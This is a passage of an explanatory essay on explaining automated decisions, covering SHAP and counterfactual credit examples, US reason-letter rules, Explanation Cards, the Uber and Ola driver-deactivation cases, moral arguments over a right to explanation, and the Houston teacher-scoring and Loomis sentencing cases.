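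Now suppose she is compared with the average applicant, and that 30% of applicants have A and 90% have B, independently, so that 27% have both. The average score is 2 × 0.3 + 0.9 + 6 × 0.27 = 3.12. Setting A to 0 for everyone lowers the average by 2.22, and then setting B to 0 lowers it by the remaining 0.9. In the opposite order, removing B lowers it by 2.52 and removing A by 0.6. Averaging over the two orders gives attributions of −1.41 for A and −1.71 for B, so the main reason is now her missed payments.

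Both calculations are right. Most applicants haven't been in the same job for five years, so her job history hardly sets her apart from the average, but her missed payments put her in a minority of 10%. The bank's choice of comparison determines which of Lipton's contrastive questions it answers.

The reversal would occur even without the bonus. If the bank scored people on 2A + B alone, the attributions would be −2 and −1 against someone with both, and −0.6 and −0.9 against the average. So the main reason depends on the comparison even when the bank uses a points table that anyone can read. Popoola and Sheppard (2026) note in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* that SHAP satisfies four axioms, which require, for example, that the shares add up to the whole difference and that an input with no effect gets nothing. But none of the axioms determines whom the bank should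 compare her with.

The borrower will probably care less about the ranking than about what to do next. If she reads −5 as five points she could gain, she might stay in her job until the five years are up and apply again, and her score would be 2. If she relied on the comparison with the average and waited for the missed payments to drop off her record, her score would be 1. She would be refused in both cases, because the bonus requires both changes, even though SHAP splits it between them.

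She can't work this out from the attributions. Another bank might use the rule 6A + 5B − 2AB. It would also give her 0 and a person with both 9, and SHAP would again give −5 and −4. But at that bank, five years in the same job would be enough, because it adds exactly 6 points. The two banks could send identical, accurate letters to borrowers who need different advice.

A counterfactual explanation, of the kind the CJEU suggested for CK, serves her better. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed a method in 2017 in which a program searches for a nearby set of facts with the opposite outcome. For this borrower the only such set is five years in the job and no missed payments, so she learns that she needs both. With hundreds of inputs there may be thousands of such sets. The bank then has to choose one, and she can't see what would happen if her facts differed slightly from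 it.

### The reasons US lenders must give

Lenders in the United States have had to give reasons for refusals since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender must give a refused applicant the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Saying only that she failed to reach the required score is not enough.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, publishes the official interpretation of this duty, *Comment for 1002.9*. The reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender scored. A lender must disclose a principal reason, such as the age of the applicant's car, even if its connection with creditworthiness is unclear. The CFPB sets no fixed number of reasons but considers more than four unlikely to help.

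The CFPB accepts several methods of selecting the reasons and describes two, which use the same comparisons as the worked example. A lender may pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below people who only just passed, or those on which she fell furthest below all applicants. At the invented bank, everyone who passes has both A and B, so comparing her with people who passed puts job history first. Comparing her with all applicants puts missed payments first, and the bank may use either method.

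The order matters little in a letter that lists both factors. It matters much more when a model has 200 inputs and the letter gives four reasons, because a factor can drop off the list when the lender changes the comparison. Both methods also assume that each factor has its own average score, as on a traditional points table, but the six-point bonus belongs to A and B jointly. The CFPB does not explain how to divide it.

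The letter's main limit is that a lender "need not describe how or why a factor adversely affected an applicant". It may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". The lender could lawfully send the borrower a letter that lists only "length of employment" and "payment history", without telling her that she must improve both.

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) told lenders that they had to give specific reasons whatever technology they used, and that a model too opaque for them to identify the reasons was no excuse. The CJEU later took the same position under the GDPR. A second CFPB circular, in 2023, warned lenders not to tick the nearest item on a sample form if it did not match the actual reason.

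The bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents (*Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal*, 2025; *Withdrawn Guidance*). According to the law firm Venable's *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents* (2025), the bureau described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final" because it intended to keep reviewing what to retain. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) points out that the statute, the regulation and the official interpretation have not changed. None of these exempts a lender that uses a black-box model, so it must still give accurate and specific reasons. But the regulator no longer explicitly warns lenders that complexity is no defence, and they may feel less pressure to choose models whose reasons they can identify.

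### When an explanation rules something out

The two banks with identical letters suggest that we can measure an explanation's worth by what it rules out. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a definition.

Günther and colleagues begin with the set F of all decision rules that the recipient thinks the bank might be using. F represents her background knowledge, for instance that the bank uses a decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no questions about one fact at a time. Once she learns her score, only the rules that would have given her that score remain, and this smaller set is called F_predict. The explanation then removes the rules that would have produced a different explanation, which leaves F_explain.

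They then draw a random sample S of other people and consider which combinations of scores the remaining rules could give them. The explanation is informative if there is some chance that the sample will reveal a difference, meaning that F_explain allows fewer combinations than F_predict. In symbols, with each set restricted to the people in the sample:

P(F_explain|S ⊊ F_predict|S) > 0

An explanation that merely repeats the score is perfectly faithful but fails this test. The attributions of −5 and −4 pass it. Suppose the borrower knows that the bank considers only A and B and that SHAP compared her with someone who has both. She can deduce that a person with only a steady job scores exactly one point more than a person with only a clean record. This eliminates many possible scoring rules, but both 2A + B + 6AB and 6A + 5B − 2AB remain, so she still doesn't know whether a steady job alone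 would be enough. An explanation can therefore pass the test without telling her this, and Günther and colleagues describe passing it as necessary but by no means sufficient for a good explanation.

Their main result is that common methods fail even this test when the model may be arbitrarily complex. The proof for SHAP relies on the fact that the borrower's SHAP values depend only on the average score and on the scores of people who share at least one exact value with her, such as the same income to the cent. A decision tree with no limit on its depth can isolate every person in a finite sample and give each of them any score without changing the borrower's SHAP values. The explanation therefore rules out no predictions for those people.

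If each path through the tree has at most K yes-or-no questions, the tree can produce at most 2^K different scores. In a large enough sample, some cases must therefore share a score, and the explanation begins to exclude some combinations. The results for the other methods follow the same pattern.

| Method | What the recipient learns | Uninformative for | Informative for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
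| Gradient | How fast the score changes at her exact position | All differentiable functions | Functions whose slope is limited and cannot change abruptly |
| SHAP | Each input's share of the score | Trees of any depth | Trees of limited depth |
| Anchor | A rule under which most people get the same outcome as she did | Trees of any depth, if the rule has exceptions | Trees of limited depth, or any tree if the rule has no exceptions |
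| Weak counterfactual | Some case with the opposite outcome | Trees of any depth, all continuous functions | Trees of limited depth |
| Strong counterfactual | The nearest case with the opposite outcome | None of the classes studied | Trees of any depth, all continuous functions |

A strong counterfactual always passes because it gives the nearest case with a different outcome, so anyone closer to the borrower than that case must get the same outcome as she did. In practice, programs search for counterfactuals by trial and error and can't guarantee they have found the nearest one, so borrowers receive weak counterfactuals. A weak counterfactual establishes the outcome for only one set of facts, not for people whose facts differ from it by a dollar or a day. Collecting more explanations doesn't help, since the negative results hold for any finite number of them.

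These worst-case results show that the borrower can't rule out a strange model with certainty, not that her bank has one. A real bank is unlikely to draw a tiny box around each customer, so she will often be right to assume that hers doesn't. Günther and colleagues leave the study of merely probable conclusions to future research. They also accept that these methods are useful for finding faults in software, where an occasional wrong conclusion does little harm. Their results cover only data in tables, not text or images.

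But even if the lender is entirely honest, the borrower cannot tell whether she is in the worst case. The same SHAP values can be uninformative to someone who knows only that the bank uses "AI" and informative to someone who knows that it uses a decision tree that asks at most four questions about any applicant. Whether a true explanation informs the borrower therefore depends partly on what the law lets the lender withhold about the type of model.

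### A card for the refused borrower

Few borrowers could make much use of knowing that their bank's decision tree is four questions deep. Günther and colleagues therefore designed Explanation Cards, which the lender would send with an ordinary explanation to tell the recipient in plain words how far they can rely on that explanation.

The refused 32-year-old in their loan example shows why a borrower needs one. The bank suggests that she increase her balance from $4,000 to $14,000. She reckons that a raise from $50,000 to $55,000 would let her save $5,000 a year, so she plans to reapply at 34. She is likely to make three assumptions:

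- Monotonicity: a balance above $14,000 or a higher income would not turn the approval back into a refusal.
- Stability of the counterfactual: the advice still holds if her other facts change somewhat on the way, since by then she will be two years older.
- Stability around the input: the same change works for people like her, for example those aged 30 to 35 who earn $45,000 to $55,000 and have less than $5,000.

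All of these can be false. As an illustration, the team trained a random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees, on census data. Changing the input slightly more than the counterfactual specified brought back the unfavourable result.

The team proved that a counterfactual with either kind of stability is informative, and that one with neither is uninformative when the model may be any continuous function. Monotonicity in one feature is not enough. The borrower would learn only about people who are exactly 32, earn exactly $50,000 and have at least $14,000, and the chance that another applicant matches her so precisely is zero. A stable region can also be too small to be useful, so the card has to give its size.

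The sample card is for an applicant in an old, standard German data set with amounts in Deutsche Marks (DM). The bank refused her because she had no savings, and it advises her to open a savings account with 100 DM in it. According to the card, this advice holds as long as she has more than 100 DM and does not open a checking account. Her housing and other loans make no difference, but changes in her job or number of dependants might alter the result. The card also shows that the bank refuses similar applicants aged under 26.5 for the same reason and gives them the same advice.

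An ordinary letter would have contained only the advice about savings. A sensible applicant might well open a checking account at the same time, and the advice would then no longer be guaranteed to work. The age limit also shows that the model takes age into account, which an applicant could raise under discrimination law. Yet the card doesn't make clear whether the advice still applies if she turns 27 while saving, the kind of change the 32-year-old had to worry about.

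The card for SHAP has to be more technical. The sample is for a doctor using a model that predicts heart disease. For one patient, a chart of SHAP values for age rose with age, although the predicted risk fell when the team increased the patient's age and kept everything else the same. The attributions for other features, such as chest pain during exercise, can also change with age, and the chart for age omits those changes, the same kind of problem that the six-point bonus caused at the invented bank. The card therefore adds lines showing the largest and smallest change in the prediction as age varies. If the lines are far apart, the doctor knows not to read the chart as the effect of age.

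The team has not yet tested whether the cards reduce misunderstandings, although it cites earlier research in which people found counterfactuals easier to understand when they covered a region rather than a single point. Designers need a separate card for each explanation method and each use. The team calculated the stable regions for the loan card from a single decision tree, where the boundaries can be read directly from the questions. Calculating them for a random forest or a neural network would be harder. A card also describes only the current model, so even accurate advice may become worthless if the bank replaces the model before the borrower reapplies. The borrower is also no better able than CK was to check what the bank wrote.

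### What legal experts found lacking

State and colleagues asked lawyers what they needed from such explanations. They approached about thirty specialists in data protection and AI, and obtained nine usable questionnaires and six interviews of about half an hour each. In the questionnaire, participants acted as in-house legal adviser to a bank whose random forest model had refused a customer a loan. The model was right about 81.5% of the time.

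Every participant saw global SHAP, a chart of how much each feature matters across all customers. Each also saw two of three local methods: SHAP for the individual customer; DiCE, which generates counterfactual examples; and LORE, which produces one rule describing the refusal and another describing what would have changed it.

Participants found global SHAP the least helpful because it contained nothing about the customer's own case. One suspected that the chart would mislead people into thinking they could improve their chances by moving money from savings to a checking account. Opinions on individual SHAP values were mixed, and some participants wanted written text instead of charts. A small majority thought the DiCE examples would help a customer contest the decision, but participants generally doubted that she could use them to check whether the decision was lawful and fair. LORE left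 them unsure how a change in another circumstance would affect the benchmark the customer had to meet, information that the counterfactual's stability would provide.

Two interviewees argued strongly that the customer should also get a justification. One of them said that the arguments a person would want to make are mostly absent from these explanations. But the interviewees disagreed about what an explanation is for. One thought it is usually for understanding causes, not for establishing lawfulness, and another cared more about an efficient procedure than about whether the rules were understandable. Almost all participants wanted the same information whether the decision was good or bad for the customer, and their answers hardly changed when the model had wrongly labelled the customer a high risk.

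Between four and nine people judged each method, so the study can't establish which is best, and State and colleagues present it as a limited illustration. The participants could also assume that the explanations were truthful. The study is more useful for showing what the explanations lacked. Explanation Cards would provide some of this, including plain text, details of the individual case and the effect of other changes, but they would not provide a justification. The German applicant could follow her card and get her loan without learning whether the bank was entitled to divide its customers at 26.5.

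### Whether lenders should have to warn against wrong conclusions

Regulation B and the GDPR do not expressly require a lender to state what a borrower should not conclude from an explanation. Günther and colleagues think whoever provides the explanation should have this responsibility. The lender can run its model on thousands of invented applicants in an afternoon, whereas the borrower sees one result. She is also the one harmed by a misunderstanding, which at the invented bank could keep her for five years in a job she might otherwise have left.

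One objection is that people can draw any number of wrong conclusions, and a list of them would soon be longer than the explanation. The CJEU requires information to be concise, and the CFPB doubts that giving more than four reasons helps. Another objection is that lenders would protect themselves with a general disclaimer. The sample card already includes a warning that changes in other features may alter the decision. This is true of almost any model, and unless the card also includes specific limits, the warning would leave the borrower with no advice she could rely on.

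These objections count against an open-ended duty to warn. A narrower duty would cover a few conclusions that borrowers predictably draw and that the lender can test: whether fixing any one of the stated reasons alone would have been enough, whether going beyond the suggested change could hurt, and whether ordinary events such as a birthday or a move would invalidate the advice. The Wiesbaden court required part of this when it held that SCHUFA must explain how changes in the data would alter the result.

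The invented bank would need only three more runs of its model to tell the applicant that five years in the same job and a clean payment record would together have been enough for approval, but that neither would have been enough alone. It could add the model's date so that the statement was not a promise of credit. A regulator with access to the model could check the statement by repeating the three runs. A letter that only lists "length of employment" and "payment history" is harder to check, because the bank can justify listing either factor first by choosing a comparison that supports that order.

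## Drivers dismissed by an app: why anyone is owed an explanation

The law gives CK and the refused borrower a claim to an explanation. Philosophers disagree about whether companies would morally owe them one if no statute required it. Lawsuits that drivers brought in Amsterdam against two ride-hailing companies, Uber and Ola, are a good test of their arguments. Uber had dismissed several of the drivers because they were accused of fraud, and had told them very little about what they had supposedly done.

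### What Uber told the drivers

The claimants were mostly London drivers, supported by the App Drivers & Couriers Union (ADCU). Dutch courts heard the case because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a case summary from a foundation that publishes information on labour law, describes how the dismissals worked. Uber notified a driver that it had deactivated his account because he had broken his contract by committing fraud. Nobody from the company spoke to him or heard his side. In a linked case, according to WageIndicator, Uber accused six drivers of fraud or "activities that may otherwise harm Uber". That wording is so broad that an innocent driver would not have known what to deny.

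Uber argued that people made the final decision. WageIndicator's *March 2021* summarises the first ruling on the deactivations, in which the Amsterdam District Court considered four drivers' cases. Uber's software looked for signs of fraud, and a driver lost his account only if two employees of its risk team agreed. The court accepted that this was human decision-making. The same month, it ordered Ola to explain the logic of a fully automated decision. According to van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), no Dutch court had recognised a right to such an explanation before.

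Six drivers had already won a reinstatement order in a separate case. ITV News' *Dutch court orders Uber to reinstate six drivers fired for app fraud* (2021) reports that the District Court found their dismissals "based solely on automated processing" and ordered Uber to pay €150,000 in fines and compensation. But Uber had not appeared in court, and said it had only just learned of the case. The court had not tested the drivers' account against Uber's, so its judgment is weak evidence of how Uber dismissed people.

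### The April 2023 judgments

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on the three linked cases on 4 April 2023. It found that the reviews by Uber's risk team in Kraków were not "much more than a purely symbolic act", in the translation given by the barrister Jacob Turner (2023). Uber could not point to a single case in which the team had contacted a driver after a first warning and a temporary block, and then used that conversation to decide whether to dismiss him. Uber also had not made clear what qualifications the reviewers had, according to the trade publication TaxiPoint.

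This was a sensible test. To prove that its review is real, a company can show that the reviewers had information the software lacked, such as the driver's own account, and that this could have changed the result. It can't rely on showing that they often overrule the software, because good software would seldom need overruling.

Because the review was symbolic, the court treated the dismissals as solely automated, which gave the drivers a right to information about the logic behind them. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), a commentary on the three judgments, describes what the court required. In the case about trip allocation and fares, Uber had to disclose the factors it took into account and their relative weight "at an aggregate level", meaning their general importance and not the sum for each driver. In the Ola case, the information had to be complete enough for the driver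 to understand the reasons for the decision. Both companies pleaded trade secrecy, but the court held that they could protect their secrets by giving partial information, and that withholding everything was neither proportionate nor necessary. It granted most of the requests but refused one driver's.

Metikoš criticises the court for applying the right to an explanation only to fully automated decisions. Under that limit, a company that gives a driver a proper hearing and then dismisses him largely because of a fraud score would not have to explain the score, though he may need the explanation just as much. Metikoš wrote before the EU's legislators added Article 86 to the AI Act, which covers decisions with human involvement but has little practical effect before December 2027. The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 goes further for this kind of work. It requires a human to make any decision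 to suspend or close a worker's account, and the platform must give written reasons by the day an automated or software-supported decision takes effect. Member States had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law.

Uber did not fully comply with the 2023 judgment. In October of that year, the District Court held that the company had still not properly explained its decisions to two drivers and that it owed €584,000 in penalties, a figure reported by ADCU. According to Silicon Republic's *Uber fined for failing to explain AI firing of drivers*, the penalty had been growing by €4,000 a day. It is unclear whether Ola complied with the order against it.

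The court found Uber's explanation to a third driver "clear and, for the time being, sufficient". An automated rule had counted the cancelled trips that earned him a fee and the trips he completed over a certain period, and calculated the ratio between them. It flagged possible fraud because he had collected a disproportionate number of fees in a short time. The driver had to go through two levels of court to get this explanation, which takes two sentences and contains no mathematics beyond a ratio.

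### The fine of 2026

In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights organisation, complained to France's data protection authority, the CNIL, on behalf of more than 170 other drivers. The case passed to the Dutch authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, which fined Uber €824,990,000 in August 2026. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, an official summary of the decision, gives two grounds: Uber had made fully automated decisions about drivers between 2018 and 2022, contrary to Article 22 of the GDPR, and had not told them enough about this, contrary to Article 13. Uber has stopped the practices and appealed against the fine.

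These decisions differed slightly from those in the Amsterdam litigation. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) lists temporary deactivation for suspected fraud, and both temporary and permanent deactivation for low customer ratings. CNIL found a "complete absence of human intervention" in all of them. The Amsterdam drivers had permanently lost their accounts for alleged fraud, after a review that the court considered symbolic. The fine therefore does not confirm the court's finding about the Kraków team, although it concerns the same company and part of the same period.

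The fine is also only partly a penalty for poor explanations. Article 13 covers the notices a company gives when it collects someone's data, not its answers to individual requests. A spokesman for the authority did tell Newman (2026), in *Uber fined €825m by Dutch privacy watchdog over driver-account deactivations*, that drivers had learned too little about the reasons for the decisions to understand or challenge them. But PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) notes that the published summary does not divide the fine between the two grounds. The fine is about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, and the legal maximum is 4%.

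Uber disputes some of the facts. In Toby Sterling's Reuters article, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the company said that fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent deactivations. It also considers the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected. In 2021, for example, it deactivated 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings. That number may matter to a court setting the fine, but it doesn't change what Uber owed each of those drivers.

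### An interest in speaking up for oneself

Kate Vredenburgh gave an influential moral argument for a right to explanation in 2022, in an article that shares the title *The Right to Explanation* with the later work on the AI Act. It rests on an interest that she calls informed self-advocacy, which is a person's ability to put her case to those who decide about her and to pursue her own aims under their rules. The argument can be set out in five steps:

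1. People spend much of their lives under institutions that have power over them and that they cannot easily leave.
2. They therefore have a strong interest in informed self-advocacy. They need to be able to plan under the rules and to contest a decision that misapplies them.
3. They cannot do either without explanations.
4. An institution that withholds explanations defeats this interest.
5. Providing explanations does not burden institutions so heavily that the burden outweighs the interest.

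If all five hold, people have a moral right to explanations from such institutions, whether or not the law recognises it.

Uber could dispute the first step, since drivers choose to use its app and are free to work for a competitor. But a driver who has bought a car for this work and relies on the income to pay his rent cannot leave without serious loss. Uber can also change or enforce its rules without his agreement. This kind of dependence is enough for the argument, which is weaker for someone who drives two evenings a month for extra money.

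The argument depends most on its fifth step. A good purpose is not enough to establish a right, because somebody has to bear the burden of fulfilling that right. The size of the burden depends on what the explanation has to contain, and drivers need different information to plan than to contest a dismissal.

### What a driver needs before and after

A hypothetical Uber driver waits outside a railway station where passengers often order two cars and cancel one. In one week he completes 20 trips and collects cancellation fees for 15 others. Uber's software flags him for cancellation-fee fraud, and he receives the message "fraudulent activity detected".

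Before he was dismissed, he needed to know what conduct could get his account closed, such as accepting trips he did not intend to complete, so that he could plan his work around the rule. Knowing the rule does not help him now, because he followed it. He needs to know that Uber is relying on the 15 cancellations, and which trips they were, so that he can reply that the passengers cancelled. He denies fraud without disputing Uber's count, because fraud depends on what he intended, and a high ratio of cancellations is only evidence of that.

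Companies object that cheats would exploit such disclosures. That is a good reason not to publish the exact threshold in advance, since a dishonest driver who knew that 15 fees triggered an alarm would stop at 14. But it doesn't justify hiding the rule about conduct, which honest drivers need and which doesn't help cheats. After accusing a driver, Uber can show him his own trips without revealing the threshold. Some information will spread as drivers compare notes, but the explanation that satisfied the court in October 2023 suggests that a company can say what it suspects without publishing its whole system.

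Deactivation for low ratings is different because Uber could announce the minimum rating in advance with little risk. Drivers usually raise their ratings by serving passengers better. A driver who fell below the minimum would know roughly why he had been deactivated, but he would still need some explanation if a group of passengers had marked him down because of his accent.

The two standards in the April 2023 judgments roughly follow this division. Drivers can use the factors and their general weights to plan, and the reasons for a particular decision to contest it. A company that discloses only the factors and weights does half of what Vredenburgh's argument requires.

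Advice on how to avoid a bad decision can also increase a company's power over the people who receive it. Pamuk argues this in *Beyond Transparency* about counterfactual explanations from governments. They help a person get what she wants, but she has to take them on authority, and whoever selects the advice gains influence over how she lives. Suppose Uber told the station driver to collect no more than five cancellation fees a week. He might start turning down trips from the station, losing income to satisfy software that was wrong about him. Pamuk adds that people who follow such advice make the system more accurate and therefore harder to reform. If honest drivers kept under the limit, the data would come to suggest that only cheats collect many fees. This is a serious objection to a right that consists only of advice, but it has less force against Vredenburgh's version, which also lets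 the driver challenge the inference from cancellations to fraud.

### Whether to judge systems by their results

Elanor Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, accepts that people have good reasons to want explanations, because they make decisions transparent, which helps people assess fairness, protect their autonomy and detect harm to society. But Taylor doubts whether automated systems can provide explanations that serve these purposes.

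Like van Fraassen, Taylor holds that a successful explanation suits its context. If someone steals a car, an engineer may want to know how the thief broke the glass, while the thief's friend wants to know why he did it. Taylor also assumes that identifying what made a difference to an event at least partly explains it. A useful explanation of an automated decision therefore has to serve the recipient's purpose by identifying factors that made a difference to the decision. Taylor argues that in many cases this purpose calls for information about reasons, which is difficult or impossible to extract from an opaque system.

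The station driver is in the friend's position. He can learn that fewer cancellations would have prevented the accusation, but he wants to know why anyone should regard his cancellations as fraudulent. Uber's rule is fairly easy to explain, because somebody wrote it and can say why. The "fraud probability score" that Ola's drivers asked about, described in WageIndicator's *April 2023*, is harder to explain if it comes from a model trained on past cases. The model may have found a pattern that predicts fraud for reasons nobody knows.

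Taylor recommends assessing such systems by their outcomes, and cites New York City's law on automated hiring, which relies partly on audits of results. Under this approach, Uber would not have to tell the driver why its software accused him, as long as the software rarely accused honest drivers and did not accuse some groups of them unfairly often.

This proposal has an advantage. Imagine that a simple rule wrongly dismisses 50 drivers a year, while an opaque model catches as much fraud and wrongly dismisses only 20. If Uber had to use the rule because it can explain it, 30 more honest drivers would lose their accounts, at least initially. If explanations helped 31 or more of the 50 win their accounts back, the rule would leave fewer drivers wrongly excluded, provided that none of the 20 could do the same. Even the reinstated drivers would lose income while they waited. Which system is better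 for drivers therefore depends partly on how often appeals succeed, and defenders of a right to explanation should not assume the answer without evidence.

But someone has to work out the figure of 20. Once Uber has closed an account, the driver makes no more trips on it, so nobody can observe whether he would have gone on to cheat. To count the wrongful dismissals, an auditor has to reopen individual cases, find out what the software reacted to, and probably ask the drivers. Uber could not cite one case that was decided by a conversation with the driver, which suggests that it had little information of this kind. The auditor could reopen only a sample of cases. Even so, judging fraud detection by its results requires some of the explanations that this approach is meant to replace.

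Another reply is that the company chose the system. If it cannot explain a dismissal, this may show that it should not use the system for dismissals, rather than that drivers have no right to an explanation. The CJEU took a similar position on credit scoring when it held that complexity is no excuse. Taylor could answer that this makes the right more burdensome, since the company must now give up the better model. That sacrifice is justified where a mistake takes away someone's livelihood and the model is only slightly more accurate, but it is harder to defend where the gain in accuracy is large.

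### The case against a right

Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg go further in *No Right to an Explanation* (2025). They distinguish several meanings of "a right to an explanation" and argue that nobody has such a right in most cases and for most kinds of explanation. On their view, an explanation could still be useful or considerate, but a company that withheld one would not usually wrong anybody.

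Many decisions on a ride-hailing app do not warrant an individual explanation. Software allocates trips all day, and letting a driver demand reasons each time a trip went to a colleague would create considerable work for very little gain. The drivers had a stronger interest in learning how the allocation works in general, which affects their earnings over months. An individual right also helps only those who use it. Research by the Dutch data protection authority, reported by PPC Land, found that nearly two in five residents did not know they had a right to human intervention in automated decisions. Using such a right can also take years, as it did for the Amsterdam drivers, who had a union's support.

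One could also protect the drivers without giving them a right to explanation. Suppose anyone accused of fraud could appeal within a week to an independent person, and Uber would lose unless it proved its case. An innocent driver could then win without learning how the software works, just as a tenant can recover her deposit when the landlord fails to produce his photographs. If this procedure serves the driver's interest in self-advocacy, the fourth step of Vredenburgh's argument fails, because withholding the explanation no longer defeats that interest.

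The alternative is attractive, but a driver facing a serious accusation would still need much of the explanation. Uber would have to present evidence, and only the driver knows that passengers at his station often order two cars. Unless he is told which trips are in dispute, the independent person may accept a plausible case that he could have answered in a sentence. He could do without the details only if Uber presented no evidence or reinstated everyone who denied the charge. Karlan and Kugelberg's conclusion is therefore persuasive for routine decisions and for technical accounts of a model, but much less so for the facts behind an accusation on which the driver's income depends. They could accept this exception, since they claim only that there is no right to an explanation in most cases.

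### A duty to consider the person

David Gray Grant, Jeff Behrends and John Basl think the debate about explanation misses part of what companies owe. In *What We Owe to Decision-Subjects* (2025), they argue that decision-makers have duties of consideration towards the people they decide about. These duties concern what decision-makers know and how they use it to decide. An opaque system makes these duties harder to fulfil, because someone who relies on its score may not know whether the score reflects facts that ought to count.

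This describes what was wrong in Kraków better than a complaint about secrecy does. Suppose the two employees saw only that the software had flagged the station driver, then confirmed his dismissal within a minute. If Uber told him this, he would have a true explanation of how he lost his account, but his main grievance would remain, because nobody had considered whether he had cheated. On this view, replacing "fraudulent activity detected" with a page of detail would not be enough unless somebody had weighed the relevant facts before dismissing him.

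The authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, made a similar point when she announced the fine. "These decisions should have been looked at first by a human being," she said in a statement quoted by PPC Land. But human review does not guarantee consideration, as the risk team showed, and two hurried employees may consider less than a well-designed program does. Consideration also takes time, and if software detects that someone is using a stolen account, a passenger's safety may depend on blocking it at once. A workable duty would let the company suspend first in urgent cases and consider the driver's side within hours, with pay if the suspicion proved false. The regulator was stricter, since it treated Uber's temporary suspensions as prohibited decisions too.

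The law may move in the opposite direction, since the European Commission's November 2025 proposal would turn Article 22 from an individual right into a list of conditions for permitted automated decisions. According to PPC Land, a company could then rely on a fully automated decision even where a human could have made it. People might still receive explanations under such a law but lose much of the legal support for the consideration that Grant and his co-authors think they are owed.

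### What follows for an accused driver

The drivers' claim to an explanation is especially strong because Uber accused them of fraud, and an accusation of fraud requires evidence. If Uber has evidence, it can describe it, so Taylor's worry about extracting reasons from an opaque system hardly arises. If it has only a score that nobody can interpret, it may have grounds to investigate a driver, but not to call him a fraudster. At a minimum, Uber should tell the driver what conduct it suspects and which trips it is relying on as evidence, and let him respond to someone who can reverse the decision.

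Uber could avoid this argument by telling the station driver that his account no longer meets its risk criteria, without mentioning fraud. He would lose the same income but have no accusation to rebut. Vredenburgh's argument would still apply, because it depends on the company's power over his work and not on how it describes his conduct. Taylor's objection would apply too, since a company can hold a high risk score against a driver without believing that he did anything wrong. An audit of the software's mistakes may help such a driver more than a letter of reasons, though he would still need the letter to show that his dismissal was one of those mistakes.

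## Teachers, a defendant and welfare claimants: systems nobody outside could check

Uber ran its own fraud software, so it could explain a rule once a court insisted. The Houston school district in Texas could not explain its teachers' scores, because it bought them from a company that kept the method secret even from the district. Courts in Texas, Wisconsin and The Hague have each ruled on a public body's use of a scoring system whose workings outsiders could not inspect. Texas teachers and Dutch welfare claimants won and a Wisconsin defendant lost, in large part because the courts differed on what a person should be able to check.

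### Houston: a score that teachers could not reproduce

From 2011 to 2015 the Houston school district rated teachers partly by how much their pupils' test results improved, using EVAAS, a statistical model owned by the software company SAS. The model compared the pupils' improvement with the statewide average for the same grade or course. The software then divided the result by its standard error, a measure of uncertainty, and used the ratio to assign one of five ratings. Teachers with a ratio below −2 received the lowest rating. The district aimed to retain no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective.

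In a simplified version, a teacher has 25 pupils whose average growth is 4.02 points below the state's, with a standard error of 2. Her ratio is −2.01, so she gets the lowest rating. If one pupil's recorded growth was one point too low, the correct average would be 3.98 points below the state's and her ratio would be −1.99. That would earn her the next rating up, so her job could depend on finding the mistake.

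She had little chance of finding it. SAS treated its equations and source code as trade secrets. The district gave teachers a general description of the method and a list of the pupils linked to them, but it never audited the scores. It also told teachers that it would not recalculate an individual score, because it would have to pay to reanalyse the whole district, which might change everyone else's results.

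The teachers' union sued on behalf of nine teachers. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas refused to dismiss their main claim, which concerned due process, before trial. The US Constitution forbids a state to take someone's property, including a job protected by contract, without due process. Earlier cases required a school district to explain a teacher's dismissal in enough detail for her to show any error. The court relied on a 1982 appeal by two air traffic controllers the government had dismissed after urine tests showed traces of cocaine. The laboratory's samples no longer existed, so the controllers could not have them retested, and a description of the laboratory's methods was not enough. The court thought the Houston teachers were in a worse position because laboratories have an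 established way to test for drugs, but experts still disagreed about how to measure good teaching.

The court did not order SAS to reveal anything. It said that if a public body makes such decisions with secret algorithms that are incompatible with due process, the remedy is "to overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact". The district could then choose another method.

The teachers lost their other claims. One was that the scores had no rational connection with effective teaching, but the Constitution lets governments use blunt tools. The court used "accuracy" to mean only that SAS had calculated the score correctly from the right data, so a teacher could win the right to check a number that was a poor measure of her work. The two sides settled in October 2017, and Education Week (2017) noted that the district, like the teachers, had been unable to see how SAS calculated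 the scores. According to the American Federation of Teachers, the settlement in practice ended dismissals based on value-added scores, because the district had no contractor "willing or able" to meet the court's standard.

### Wisconsin: a secret score with warnings attached

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. Prosecutors believed he had also driven the car during a shooting, which he denied. His presentence report included scores from COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, which rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The judge mentioned the scores when he ruled out probation, and sentenced Loomis to six years in prison followed by five under supervision.

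The program's developer, Northpointe, kept secret how it weighed the factors and calculated the scores. Loomis argued that he therefore could not check whether the court had sentenced him on accurate information. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin rejected his appeal in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Loomis's report listed 21 questions and their answers, including that he had 12 previous arrests, and he could correct any wrong answers. He and the judge had seen the same report, and he could argue that other facts made the scores unreliable.

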